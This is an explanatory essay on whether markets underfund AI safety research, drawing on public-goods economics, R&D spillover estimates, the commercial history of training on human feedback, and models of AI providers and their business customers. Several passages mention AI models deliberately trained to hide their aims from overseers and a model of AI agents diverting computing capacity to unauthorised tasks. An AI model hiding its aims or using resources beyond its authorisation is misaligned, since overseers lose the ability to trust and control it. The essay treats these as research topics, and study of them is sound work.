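# AI safety research as a public good: why markets may underfund it, and what prizes, subsidies and philanthropy can do

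## What a public good is, and what counts as AI safety research

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and to prevent serious harm from them. AI companies (the firms that develop the most advanced AI models) pay for some of it, and governments, universities and charitable donors pay for the rest. It mostly produces knowledge, such as a training method, a test, or an explanation of why a model misbehaved. Once a result is published, every AI company can use it at the same time, and it protects people who never paid for it. Economists call something with these properties a public good, and they generally predict that private buyers will pay for too little of it.

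The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, so companies may have too little reason to invest in preventing them. Whether these arguments hold for AI safety research depends a good deal on the kind of research.

### What the research includes

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which AI scientists from several countries drew up at a conference, divides AI safety research into three stages: building trustworthy systems, evaluating the risks of existing systems, and monitoring systems after release and intervening when they go wrong. Alignment research is the part of the field that tries to get systems to do what people intend. It overlaps with capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able, whether or not that makes them safer.

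To work out who will pay for research, we can ask how much a company would want the results if it cared only about its own profits. Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to pay for research on training models to follow instructions, because customers notice the difference immediately and a chatbot that misreads requests sells badly. Tests of whether a model can help someone break into a computer network are a mixed case, because the company learns something about its own product but much of the benefit goes to regulators and network owners. In work on "model organisms of misalignment", researchers deliberately train a model to have a fault, such as hiding its aims from its overseers, to study how the fault arises and which tests catch it. Nobody wants to buy the faulty model, and the work is a precaution that is useful only if the danger is real.

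Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. They identified three possible gaps: model organisms, multi-agent safety (risks that arise when AI systems interact) and safety by design (for instance, formal proofs that a system will behave in a certain way).

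### Four kinds of good

A public good is non-rivalrous and non-excludable. The economist Paul Samuelson supplied the first property in 1954, meaning that one person's use of a good leaves no less of it for others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Sally cannot eat a grain of rice that Bob has eaten, but both can enjoy the same Bruckner symphony. Richard Musgrave added non-excludability a few years later, meaning that people who have not paid for the good cannot be kept from benefiting. If Bob pays for a streetlight, for example, he cannot stop his neighbour from walking home by it. A good can have both properties, only one of them, or neither, which gives four kinds of good.

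| Kind of good | Rival? | Excludable? | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A bowl of rice | An hour of computing time on an AI chip |
| Common-pool resource | Yes | No | Fish in the open sea | The time of volunteers who maintain free software and must sort through AI-written bug reports |
| Club good | No | Yes | A film in a cinema | A catalogue of attacks on AI models that only member companies may read |
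| Public good | No | No | Street lighting | A published test that anyone may run on any model |

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the case for the last entry. A benchmark, meaning a standard test of what AI models can do, is non-rival and non-excludable once it serves as a public standard. Research groups, regulators and firms deciding which model to buy can all use it without interfering with each other. It also becomes less useful as models improve, so somebody has to keep paying for new ones.

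A good can move from one category in the table to another. Radio broadcasts used to be a public good because anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology made it practical to exclude people who had not paid. Similarly, a safety finding is a public good if the company that made it publishes it, but a club good if the company shares it only with chosen partners. How often companies withhold their findings is an empirical question.

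Stephen Enke raised a similar objection to Samuelson's definition in 1955, as Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician*. Enke argued that highways, hospitals, libraries and most other things governments provide do not fit it, because each user gets better service when others stay away. Samuelson agreed, replying that he had described an extreme case and that most of what governments legitimately do blends that extreme with its opposite. AI safety research is also a blend, and work on instruction-following is much closer to a private good than work on model organisms.

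### How much to supply, and why voluntary payment falls short

With a private good such as bread, each person buys until the next loaf is worth less to her than its price. A public good needs a different rule, because everybody uses the same unit. Samuelson's condition is to add up what one more unit is worth to each person, and to keep supplying the good until that total has fallen to the cost of the unit:

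MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the value of one more unit to the first person (her marginal benefit), n is the number of people, and MC is the cost of producing that unit (the marginal cost).

Suppose ten households share a dark street and a streetlight costs $400. The first light is worth $100 to each household, a second would be worth $60 and a third $30. Across all ten households, that comes to $1,000, $600 and $300, so the street should have two lights. But no household would buy even the first alone, because it would pay $400 for something worth $100 to it.

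Sharing the cost of a public good is difficult because of free riding, which means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two people. A radio station costs 150 to set up and is worth 100 to Bob and 100 to Sally. If Sally contributes, Bob gains 25 by splitting the bill with her and 100 by leaving her to pay all of it. If she doesn't contribute, he loses 50 by paying for the station alone and breaks even by not paying. Bob is better off not paying in either case, and so is Sally, so the station isn't built, even though both would have preferred to split the bill.

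Real people are somewhat more generous than this, and according to the same encyclopedia entry, experiments challenge the standard analysis to some extent. The theory also doesn't always predict zero supply. A party that benefits enough from the first units will buy them for itself and then stop, because it counts only its own benefit. So the theory generally predicts a shortfall, and its size varies from good to good.

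A government can tax everyone and buy the good, but it has to find out what the good is worth to people, and anyone who expects her tax to rise with her stated valuation has reason to understate it. Samuelson recognised this problem but, on Hammond's reading, offered no workable solution. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) states Samuelson's condition with the proviso that taxes must not distort people's choices, which in practice they do. For safety research, people's valuations also depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is, and they disagree widely about that.

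### Why knowledge is a special case

Thomas Jefferson compared passing on an idea to lighting one candle from another, which gives the second person light without taking any from the first. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) uses the image to introduce the point that an idea's value to any single buyer generally does not match its value to society. The spillover is the part of the value to society that goes to people other than the one who paid. Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 built the economics of research on this observation.

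Research is expensive to do, but its results cost almost nothing to copy. Society would therefore benefit most if each result were free to everyone as soon as it existed, but then whoever paid for the research would earn nothing from it. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why selling the result is also hard. Any buyer can copy the information and pass it on, which destroys the seller's monopoly. Buyers also can't tell what the information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it. For example, if an AI company offers a rival a method for detecting when a model is lying, the rival will want to know how the method works before paying, and the explanation may be all it needs. Arrow suggested that buyers in this position might rely on what that general kind of information has been worth in the past, which is a poor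 guide to the value of any particular finding.

Arrow expected private firms to underinvest in research for this reason, and also because research carries risks that nobody will insure and because a finding costs the same to produce however many people use it. He thought the shortfall would be worst for basic research, which is mainly used as an input to other research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the argument to AI and suggests that exploratory safety research is very likely undersupplied. It leaves open how much of the research that AI safety needs is exploratory and how much is incremental improvement of known methods, for which the argument is much weaker.

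Patents and secrecy give the funder back some control. A patent lets its owner charge for the use of an invention, while a trade secret lets a firm use a finding without telling anyone. According to the National Academies, patents matter a great deal in pharmaceuticals and less in computing. Both protections are incomplete because employees take what they know to new jobs, and using a finding in a product tends to reveal at least part of it. Arrow also gave the example of a metal found to resist heat. Even if the discoverer could charge everyone who used the metal, the discovery might prompt a second inventor to test related metals, and no patent law could provide a way to calculate what he owed the discoverer.

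Where the barriers work, they stop people from using a finding that they could otherwise have used for free. If the finding is a safety method, some companies then run less safe models than they could have. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, was more worried about the effect on later research. He argued that technology advances through many competing attempts that build on one another, and that the owner of a patent on a scientific result can decide who gets to make those attempts. In several cases, owners had used that power to keep rival researchers out.

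Nelson had also come to think that his and Arrow's early papers relied too heavily on market failure. Saying that markets supply research badly does not explain what universities or public laboratories do well. This matters when discussing remedies, because an outside funder has to choose how to pay as well as how much.

Push funding is paid before the work is done, as with a grant or a tax credit, while pull funding, such as a prize or a commitment to buy, is paid only for a result. Charles Hitch, commenting on Arrow's paper, described the US military moving from pull to push. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense and the Army Air Corps gave the winner a production contract. By the early 1960s the Air Force was choosing among drawings and paying for development, because a new aircraft or missile could cost up to $2 billion to develop and no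 company could risk that. Hitch thought the newer system encouraged over-optimistic proposals and left the chosen firm without competition. Arrow was less critical of it, arguing that payment by results would expose researchers to risks they could only partly hedge, and that firms paid for their costs still had to perform well enough to win the next contract.

### Best effort, total effort and weakest effort

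Public goods also differ in whose effort determines how much of the good is provided. The economist Scott Barrett distinguished three cases in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). In the first, the amount depends on the single best effort. The March of Dimes, an American charity, paid for the research behind both polio vaccines, which the rest of the world could then use. In the second, it depends on the total effort, as with cutting greenhouse gases, where a tonne avoided in one country counts the same as a tonne avoided anywhere else. In the third, it depends on the weakest effort, as with eradicating a disease, which fails if a single country fails.

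A party has reason to pay for a best-effort good alone when its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, as the United States did with polio vaccines. No party benefits that much from research on diseases that afflict only poor countries. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of the world's health research money went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the poorest people. Similarly, no AI company acting alone would buy a $10 million study worth $3 million to it, however much the study was worth to others. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) observes that even a country that would gain from paying may hold back in the hope that another will pay first.

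Weakest-effort goods can fail even when the gains are very large. Smallpox eradication nearly failed, although it cost roughly $100 million more than controlling the disease would have and has saved the world about $1.35 billion a year.

AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, applied Barrett's scheme to AI systems far more capable than people, assuming that governments would build them. It classed the technical problems, such as keeping control of a system and giving it the right values, as single-best-effort goods, like defence against asteroids. If one team solves them, everyone has the solution. This seems right for a finished finding but fits the research leading to it less well, since on Nelson's account progress comes from many attempts that build on each other, which is closer to total effort.

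Using the knowledge is another matter. The post puts refraining from a race under a further heading of Barrett's, "mutual restraint", alongside the non-use of nuclear weapons. Safe deployment also looks like a weakest-effort good, at least for the worst dangers. If one badly controlled system can do damage everywhere, then the least careful company sets the level of protection for everybody, much as one country's misuse of antibiotics can breed resistant bacteria that spread to the others. (For harms that stay with a company's own customers, total effort is the better description.)

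The type of public good affects what money can do. In the version of Barrett's table that AI Impacts reproduces, single-best-effort goods may need shared financing but are seldom hard to enforce. Mutual restraint needs no financing but is hard to enforce, and weakest-effort goods are usually hard to enforce too. A grant can pay for a better safety method, but it doesn't give the least careful company a reason to adopt it.

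## The case that markets fund too little safety research

Even a company that takes the dangers of AI seriously has to justify its research budget, and much of the benefit of safety research goes to others. People who think markets fund too little of it argue that companies fund some but stop when another dollar would still be worth several dollars to society as a whole.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) make much the same argument in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* and describe how widely it has spread. In September 2024, for example, AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice, where they called for the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good and recommended new funds for independent safety research.

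### One study and five companies

Suppose a study would show how to detect that a model is hiding its aims. It would cost $10 million. The finding would be worth $3 million to each of five AI companies and $85 million to everyone else, or $100 million in all. (These are made-up numbers.)

No company will buy the study alone, because it costs $10 million and is worth only $3 million to each company. But it is worth $15 million to all five together, so if each paid $2 million, each would come out $1 million ahead.

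But each company would do better still by staying out. If one refuses to pay, the other four can go ahead at $2.5 million each and still gain $500,000 apiece, while the company that refused gets the full $3 million benefit for nothing. If two refuse, the remaining three would have to pay $3.33 million each for something worth $3 million to each of them, so the study doesn't happen. A contract under which nobody pays unless all five sign would remove the temptation, because a company that refused would lose the study as well. But the fifth company knows that once the other four have signed, they have a reason to drop the condition and fund the study themselves.

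Even if all five sign, the companies compare the $10 million cost only with their own $15 million benefit, ignoring the $85 million that goes to outsiders. They would still fund the study at that cost. If it cost $40 million, they would turn it down however well they cooperated, although the world would gain a net $60 million from it. With these benefits, free riding can prevent the study when it costs less than $15 million, while the uncounted benefits to outsiders are the obstacle when it costs between $15 million and $100 million.

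| Cost of the study | One company alone | Five companies together | Everyone together | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $3 million | Gains | Gain | Gain | None, though each may wait for another to pay |
| $3 million to $15 million | Loses | Gain | Gain | Free riding among companies |
| $15 million to $100 million | Loses | Lose | Gain | Benefits to outsiders that no company counts |
| Over $100 million | Loses | Lose | Lose | None: the study isn't worth its cost |

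An agreement among the companies can deal with free riding, but it can't bring in the outsiders' $85 million. In practice, a government or a charitable donor usually has to pay on the outsiders' behalf. Some outsiders are also customers, and a company may be able to charge them for a safer product, which gives it some commercial reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies AI to several competing businesses and finds that the supplier may still invest too little because its customers don't pay it for the full benefit.

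The number of companies also matters, but its effect depends on what we hold fixed. Suppose first that the finding is worth $3 million to every company, however many there are. It would be worth $6 million to two companies together, which is less than its $10 million cost, so they wouldn't fund it even if they trusted each other completely. It would be worth $150 million to fifty companies, and an equal share of the cost would be $200,000 each. Any four could still fund it at a profit, but each of the fifty may wait in the hope that four others will pay.

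Suppose instead that the finding is worth $15 million to the industry, and companies divide that between them. With two companies, each gets $7.5 million. Neither would gain by buying the study alone, so neither can hope that the other will. With fifty, each gets $300,000, and at least 34 have to share the cost. A monopolist would buy the study. On this version, concentration in the industry reduces free riding, but companies still ignore the $85 million in benefits to outsiders, however many companies there are. Since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, the benefits to outsiders are probably the harder part of the problem to fix.

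### Measured returns to research

The example assumes a large gap between the private return to research (what it yields to its funder) and the social return (what it yields to everyone, including the funder). Economists have measured this gap for research and development (R&D) in general. Measuring it is hard because other firms can learn from one firm's research, which raises their output, but can also lose customers to that firm.

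Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects by measuring how similar each pair of firms was in technology, using the kinds of patents they held, and in products, using the industries they sold in. When two firms share a technology but sell different things, each can learn from the other's research without losing customers. The loss of business dominates when firms compete for the same customers with different technologies. Because research and productivity might also rise together when a whole field is doing well, they used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. From data on 705 listed American firms from the early 1980s to 2001, they concluded that social returns were at least twice private returns.

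Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. Their calculation is simple enough to set out:

Private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6%

Social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

The 2.345 is a typical firm's output divided by its accumulated research spending. The other numbers measure how strongly output responds to research: 0.015 is the effect of a firm's research on its own output, 0.043 is the effect through business it takes from rivals, and 0.231 is the effect on firms with similar technology. An extra dollar of research therefore adds about 14 cents a year to the output of the firm that pays for it and about 58 cents to the output of all firms combined. The 2013 study's figures were 21 and 55 cents. The ratio rose to about four to one mainly because the estimate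 of the private return fell. Lucking and colleagues found no clear trend in either return over the thirty years.

Business taken from rivals makes up about three-quarters of the private return in this calculation (0.043 out of 0.058). It doesn't change the social return, because one firm's gain is another's loss. If AI companies are similar, they have most reason to pay for research that wins customers from one another, and a study of deliberately faulty models seems unlikely to do that.

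The calculation is rough because it treats all firms as equal in size and equally connected, and assumes that the statistical relationships are causal. But quite different methods also produce high estimates of social returns. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) uses economy-wide figures and allows for factors such as delays before inventions spread. ITIF (2021), a Washington technology policy think tank, gives the paper's result for the United States as about $5 of social gain per dollar of R&D. This is an average over all research, so it is a weaker guide than Lucking's figures to the return on the next dollar.

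Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, find high returns to publicly funded research, which they regard as broadly in line with those for private research. ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025) reports their estimate as 140 to 210 percent. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) gives a range of £5 to £20 of social value for each pound spent. These figures all suggest high returns, but they are not directly comparable because some are rates of return and others are total benefits per unit of spending.

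Nobody has measured the private and social returns to AI safety research. The method that Bloom and his colleagues used would be hard to apply, because they traced knowledge through patents, whereas AI safety researchers have mostly shared their work through open papers and code. The method also counts only what firms produce. Frontier Economics, a consultancy that reviewed studies of this kind, points out that they leave out effects on health, wellbeing and the environment, and so almost certainly understate the full social return. That omission matters more for safety research than for most research, because the benefit of preventing a harm such as a cyberattack doesn't appear in firms' sales.

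The general mechanism seems to apply to safety research too. Knowledge leaks from the firms that pay for it in a wide range of industries, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that it leaks more from intangible assets such as algorithms than from other assets. The four-to-one ratio may not apply, however. In the running example, that ratio would make a study worth $3 million to its funder worth only $12 million to everyone, which barely justifies spending $10 million. The example assumes a ratio of about thirty-three to one. Anyone who thinks safety research is badly underfunded, rather than underfunded to the same degree as other research, needs a reason to expect an unusually large gap between its value to the funder and its value to everyone.

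The closest thing to direct evidence is a survey of machine learning experts, cited in the same paper on insurance. Asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, 70% answered "more" or "much more". When the examples in the question also covered frequent, less serious harms such as biased decisions, the total stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". The paper interprets this as a sign that research on catastrophic risks is the most neglected. The survey is weak evidence about returns, since respondents can want more research without knowing whether it would repay its cost. But it fits the theory, because rare disasters don't drive customers away month by month, so a company gains little in the market by preventing them.

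### Free riding among nations

A government can fund the study by taxing the people who would benefit, but it can tax only its own residents, and the finding would protect people everywhere. Blomquist and colleagues therefore argue that countries, like companies, collectively fund too little safety research because each can benefit from research that others pay for.

In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) estimate that the worldwide returns to American public research outside defence are roughly twice the returns within the United States, so the country captures about half of the benefit it pays for. Their findings suggest that the rest spreads partly through openly accessible science and partly through trade in equipment that embodies the new knowledge.

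If the United States captured half the value of the $10 million study, it would get $50 million and should fund the study without waiting for other countries. A country that captured 2% would get only $2 million, so it should not fund the study alone. If the study cost $60 million, even the United States would decline to fund it, although it would still be worth $100 million to the world. However, De Souza and colleagues' rough calculation is about productivity. Protection from a worldwide catastrophe would benefit everyone alive, and only about 4% of them live in the United States. If Americans got 4% of the benefit, their government would have reason to turn down even the $10 million study.

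If a country gains enough from a public good to pay for it whatever other countries do, it belongs to what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group". Blomquist and colleagues think the great powers may be in this position for some parts of AI safety. A great power might, for instance, set and enforce standards mainly for its own benefit that also protect others. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting separately could make competition between them worse.

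Rivalry gives countries another reason to neglect safety. A government may fear that if it spends resources on safety, a rival will spend the same resources on offensive AI or economic advantage. Both then neglect safety, though both would be better off if neither did. This fear seems more likely to stop governments from accepting slower development than from funding research, because $10 million is trivial in a contest between great powers. The temptation to let someone else pay is probably a bigger obstacle to funding research.

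### Doubts about the public-good label

Blomquist and fifteen colleagues have reservations about calling AI safety a global public good, though they note that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every point. They worry mainly that the label would weaken the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems. At present there is a clear moral argument that these developers should make their systems safe. If safety becomes something that all of humanity must supply together, the companies can more easily present it as partly someone else's job.

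This worry is reasonable about safety in general, but it is a weaker objection to funding research. A company's duty to test its own model before release is not a public good and should stay with the company, but a published testing method is a public good no matter who has to use it. Official statements rarely draw this distinction. The Venice scientists, for example, called AI safety as a whole a public good.

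The paper also raises the possibility that calling safety research a public good could discourage private spending on it. If companies expect governments to make them share their findings while they bear the cost, they may do less research. Arrow described this dilemma for all knowledge, and the label doesn't solve it. Anyone who wants companies to share more has to pay them for it or accept that they will do less research, at least where they had hoped to profit from keeping a finding to themselves.

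Some of the doubts concern poorer countries. Their governments may see safety requirements as a brake on development, as many saw limits on emissions. In the climate negotiations, that concern led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share a goal but don't all carry the same burden. Free research findings impose no such burden, but poorer countries can't use them without computing power and trained people, which are scarce and expensive. A finding that is open to everyone may therefore be useful to only a few. Blomquist and colleagues add that much safety work also makes AI more capable, which gives states a reason not to share it.

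### Why AI risk is a hard case for markets

The economist James Miller, who has written a free-market textbook, is more pessimistic than most of the people discussed so far. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, he argues that AI combines nearly all the known weaknesses of markets. He builds up to this by starting with a bakery and making the harm it causes harder to deal with at each step.

Miller first supposes that the bakery is only noisy and has few neighbours, so they can settle the matter with it privately, perhaps for compensation or free bread. If the bakery pollutes a whole city's air, too many people are affected for private bargaining to work, but the city government can measure and regulate the pollution. If the pollution spreads around the world, no single government has authority over it, and countries have to cooperate, which they do badly even on climate change. Miller then supposes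 that the benefits come now and the damage much later. A homeowner will repair a roof that is due to fail in ten years, because buyers will pay more for the house, but politicians get no such reward for looking ahead. Finally, he supposes that people disagree about whether the pollution is harmful at all, nobody knows when its effects will appear, and political leaders don't understand how it works.

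Miller thinks the risk that AI will cause human extinction has all of these features. Meanwhile, the profits from building more powerful AI are immediate and could reach trillions of dollars.

Miller writes about a harm that companies impose on others by developing dangerous AI, while the running example is about a benefit that companies give away, but the two are connected. If the bakery had to compensate its neighbours for the noise, it would be willing to pay for research on quieter ovens. Similarly, much of the $85 million in the example is probably harm that AI companies would otherwise cause to other people. If the companies had to pay for that harm, they would count it when deciding whether to buy the study. So a government that can't easily fund research might still increase it by making companies liable, provided that they could pay and a court could trace the harm to them. Miller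 gives reasons to doubt both conditions in the last few steps of the argument.

His argument is explicitly for people who already believe that AI smarter than humans would seriously threaten human existence, and he offers no evidence for that belief. Someone who thinks the worst outcomes are ordinary accidents would go no further than the comparison with a polluted city, a problem that governments have often handled fairly well.

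### Whether safety research deserves special treatment

A sceptic can accept the argument so far and still see no case for singling out safety research. Spillovers occur in all kinds of research, including battery chemistry and crop breeding, and the four-to-one ratio that Lucking and colleagues found is an average across American listed firms in many industries. On this view, the natural response is a general subsidy for research, which spares officials from guessing which fields matter most. A special subsidy for safety would also draw talented people away from other fields with a similar claim on public money.

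This objection would succeed if spillovers were the only argument. The best reply is that too little safety research could do far more harm than too little research of most other kinds, and that the harm may be irreversible.

A company can't lose more than it has. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, its owners lose the same amount whether the damage is $100 billion or $10 trillion, so they have no financial reason to pay for research that would prevent the larger disaster but not the smaller one. The economy is also largely uninsured against AI catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure.

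Investors won't necessarily be cautious enough, even though a catastrophe would hurt them too. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks. The more they divert, the more likely a loss that hits the whole economy. Market prices limit this diversion somewhat, because useful AI work becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. But each investor is too small to affect the chance of the common loss, so they treat that risk as given when deciding how much AI capacity to buy. As a group, they can therefore buy more than is good for them.

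Pinter also looks at spending on checks that make AI agents less likely to divert capacity. This spending doesn't always help if firms add it to what they already do. When every firm checks more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and some of the diversion returns. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to checking, however, can leave people better off. This result is theoretical, and the problem appears modest for now. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values for the simplest version of the model, their central answers implied little diversion and little extra danger from the common loss. More pessimistic values gave much greater losses.

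The reply is stronger when mistakes cannot be reversed. If companies spend too little on battery research, a better battery arrives some years late, and people miss its benefits in the meantime. People can also learn from mistakes. Blomquist and colleagues describe how the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to safer reactors in the United States and eventually contributed to international standards. They suggest that AI safety might develop in the same way, beginning with local problems, but warn that the chance to correct mistakes may shrink or vanish once advanced systems are in use. If the first serious failure cannot be reversed, a finding that arrives a year later is too late to help, however much funding increases afterwards.

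This reply supports special treatment only for research that bears on severe and lasting harm. It gives little support to work on making chatbots follow instructions, where mistakes mostly do little damage and are easy to notice. How much extra money it justifies depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how far research can reduce the danger, which economists such as Charles Jones have tried to estimate. The same argument applies to research on preventing pandemics, which also guards against enormous harms that fall mostly on people who never paid for the research. A government that accepts the argument for AI safety should be willing to apply it there as well.

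## The case that AI companies have their own reasons to pay for safety

A company that sells access to an AI model loses business when the model ignores instructions, makes things up or insults people. It may also have to pay damages when the model harms somebody. People who doubt that markets badly underfund safety research usually start from these two facts. They can accept that findings spill over to others and still argue that a company's own share of the benefit is often large enough to pay for the work. On this view, the $3 million in the running example understates that share for much real research.

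### How training on human feedback became a product feature

The best example for this view is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, to get a system to do what people intend when nobody can write the goal down precisely. They then used it to teach language models to summarise text.

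By 2022 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word on a web page. GPT-3 often didn't do what customers asked, which is a different skill. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team dealt with this. The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors also ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team trained GPT-3 on customers' prompts to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

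The contractors preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the retrained model also had 175 billion, the contractors preferred it 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come only from text the user supplied, the retrained models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so OpenAI could offer a better product at a lower cost.

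OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. It had published the method, so rivals could copy it without paying. By 2023, *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, a survey of alignment research, already described reward models trained on human comparisons as a popular strategy. Developing the method was still worthwhile for OpenAI because the company had its own product to improve.

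The same experiments also suggest where the commercial motive is weaker. When users asked for respectful answers, the retrained models produced about 25% fewer toxic ones than GPT-3, but they did no better on tests of bias. They also lost some ability on standard language tasks, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The team removed most of this loss by mixing some of the original training back in. A company would be less keen on a safety method if it couldn't reduce the loss so easily. And because the training rewards whatever the contractors liked, it does nothing to discourage faults that they couldn't see.

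It seems largely right to call this capability research, funded to make models more useful, that also made them somewhat safer. That doesn't count against the view that companies have their own reasons to pay for safety, because if making a model safer also makes it easier to sell, nobody else has to pay for the research.

### A beneficiary large enough to pay alone

Companies, like countries, can form what Olson called a "privileged group", in which one member gains enough from a shared benefit to pay for all of it. This is more likely when the group is small or its members are very unequal. For example, the owner of a vast estate might find it worthwhile to campaign alone for a lower property tax, even though every cottage owner in the district would benefit too.

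Suppose that one of the five AI companies in the running example would gain $12 million from the study, perhaps because it has the most customers to lose if a model turns out to be hiding its aims. The other four would still gain $3 million each, and everyone else $85 million. That company would come out $2 million ahead even if it paid the full $10 million itself, so it has reason to fund the study, which would then produce $109 million in total benefits.

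Each of its rivals gains $3 million without paying anything, which is more than the large company gains after paying for the study. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The large company could ask the others to contribute, but it has little to bargain with. If it threatened to cancel the study, they would know that cancelling would cost it $2 million.

A large beneficiary also stops funding research too early. Say a follow-up study would cost $10 million and be worth $6 million to the large company and $50 million to everybody else. The large company won't fund it. Olson's argument therefore gives good reason to expect some safety research from the biggest companies, but little reason to expect enough.

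### A model of who pays for safety

Most AI companies sell to other businesses, which use the model to serve their own customers. Tsoy works out what each side would spend on safety if it cared only about profit. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use the same company's model to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the basic version of the economic model, the AI company (the "provider") loses nothing directly.

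The two sides make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every agency.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency chooses how much further safety training to do for its own purposes.
4. The agencies compete for travellers by deciding how much to sell.

Safety enters through an agency's cost of serving each traveller:

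cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of data in the agency's own safety training, and n is the amount in the provider's, including the safety the model starts with. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general training data are less useful to a travel agency than data about travel. The constant a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grow. When the provider does more safety training, the agencies do less, but the combined amount never falls.

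Tsoy finds that the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of its new customers come from rivals. The agency counts those customers as a gain, although for the industry they are no gain at all. By Tsoy's formulas, a small cut in one agency's costs is worth this many times as much to the agency as to the industry:

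(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

Here m is the number of agencies, and γ measures how similar their services are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five agencies and a γ of 0.5, the ratio is 3.5 / 1.5, or about 2.3. If the services are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and the agencies don't overspend, since they have no customers to take from each other.

This is overspending only if we count profits alone. Travellers also benefit when costs fall, and if we include their benefit, the same five agencies spend slightly too little. By this broader measure, they spend too much only if their services are more alike, with γ above about 0.6. But competition also gives agencies a reason to do less safety training, because adding more agencies squeezes profits and leaves each with less business to protect.

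The provider has a different problem, because it spends money on safety before it negotiates its fees. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and has as much bargaining power as each agency, so that it gets half of the model's value to them. If it spends an extra $1 million on safety and this saves the agencies $1.5 million in total, its fees rise by only $750,000. It would lose $250,000, so it doesn't make the investment, even though the provider and the agencies together would be $500,000 better off. The agencies would be willing to pay more as a group for the safer model. But each negotiates alone, over a model that already exists, and has no reason to pay for the benefit to the others, so the free-riding problem arises among customers too.

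But the provider doesn't always spend too little on safety. Rivalry makes the agencies willing to pay extra for it, and if the provider does all the safety training, these extra payments can offset the money it loses in bargaining. In a rough extension to several providers, Tsoy argues that competition between them would lower their fees without changing their safety spending, as long as switching was costly for customers.

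Tsoy also compares what a regulator could do:

| Measure | Safety spending | Profits | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety standard, with audits | Rises if the standard is above the current level | Fall if the standard is strict | Administration only |
| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Fall | None |
| Subsidies for safety spending | Rises | Rise | Pays for the subsidy |

A moderate standard for the provider can increase the industry's total profit when the agencies also do safety training, because it makes the provider do work that the agencies wanted but wouldn't pay for separately. A very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies, such as tax credits, should go to the agencies if they do safety training of their own, since more money for them then raises the total, and to the provider if they do none. The regulator could recover part of the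 cost by taxing both the provider and the agencies.

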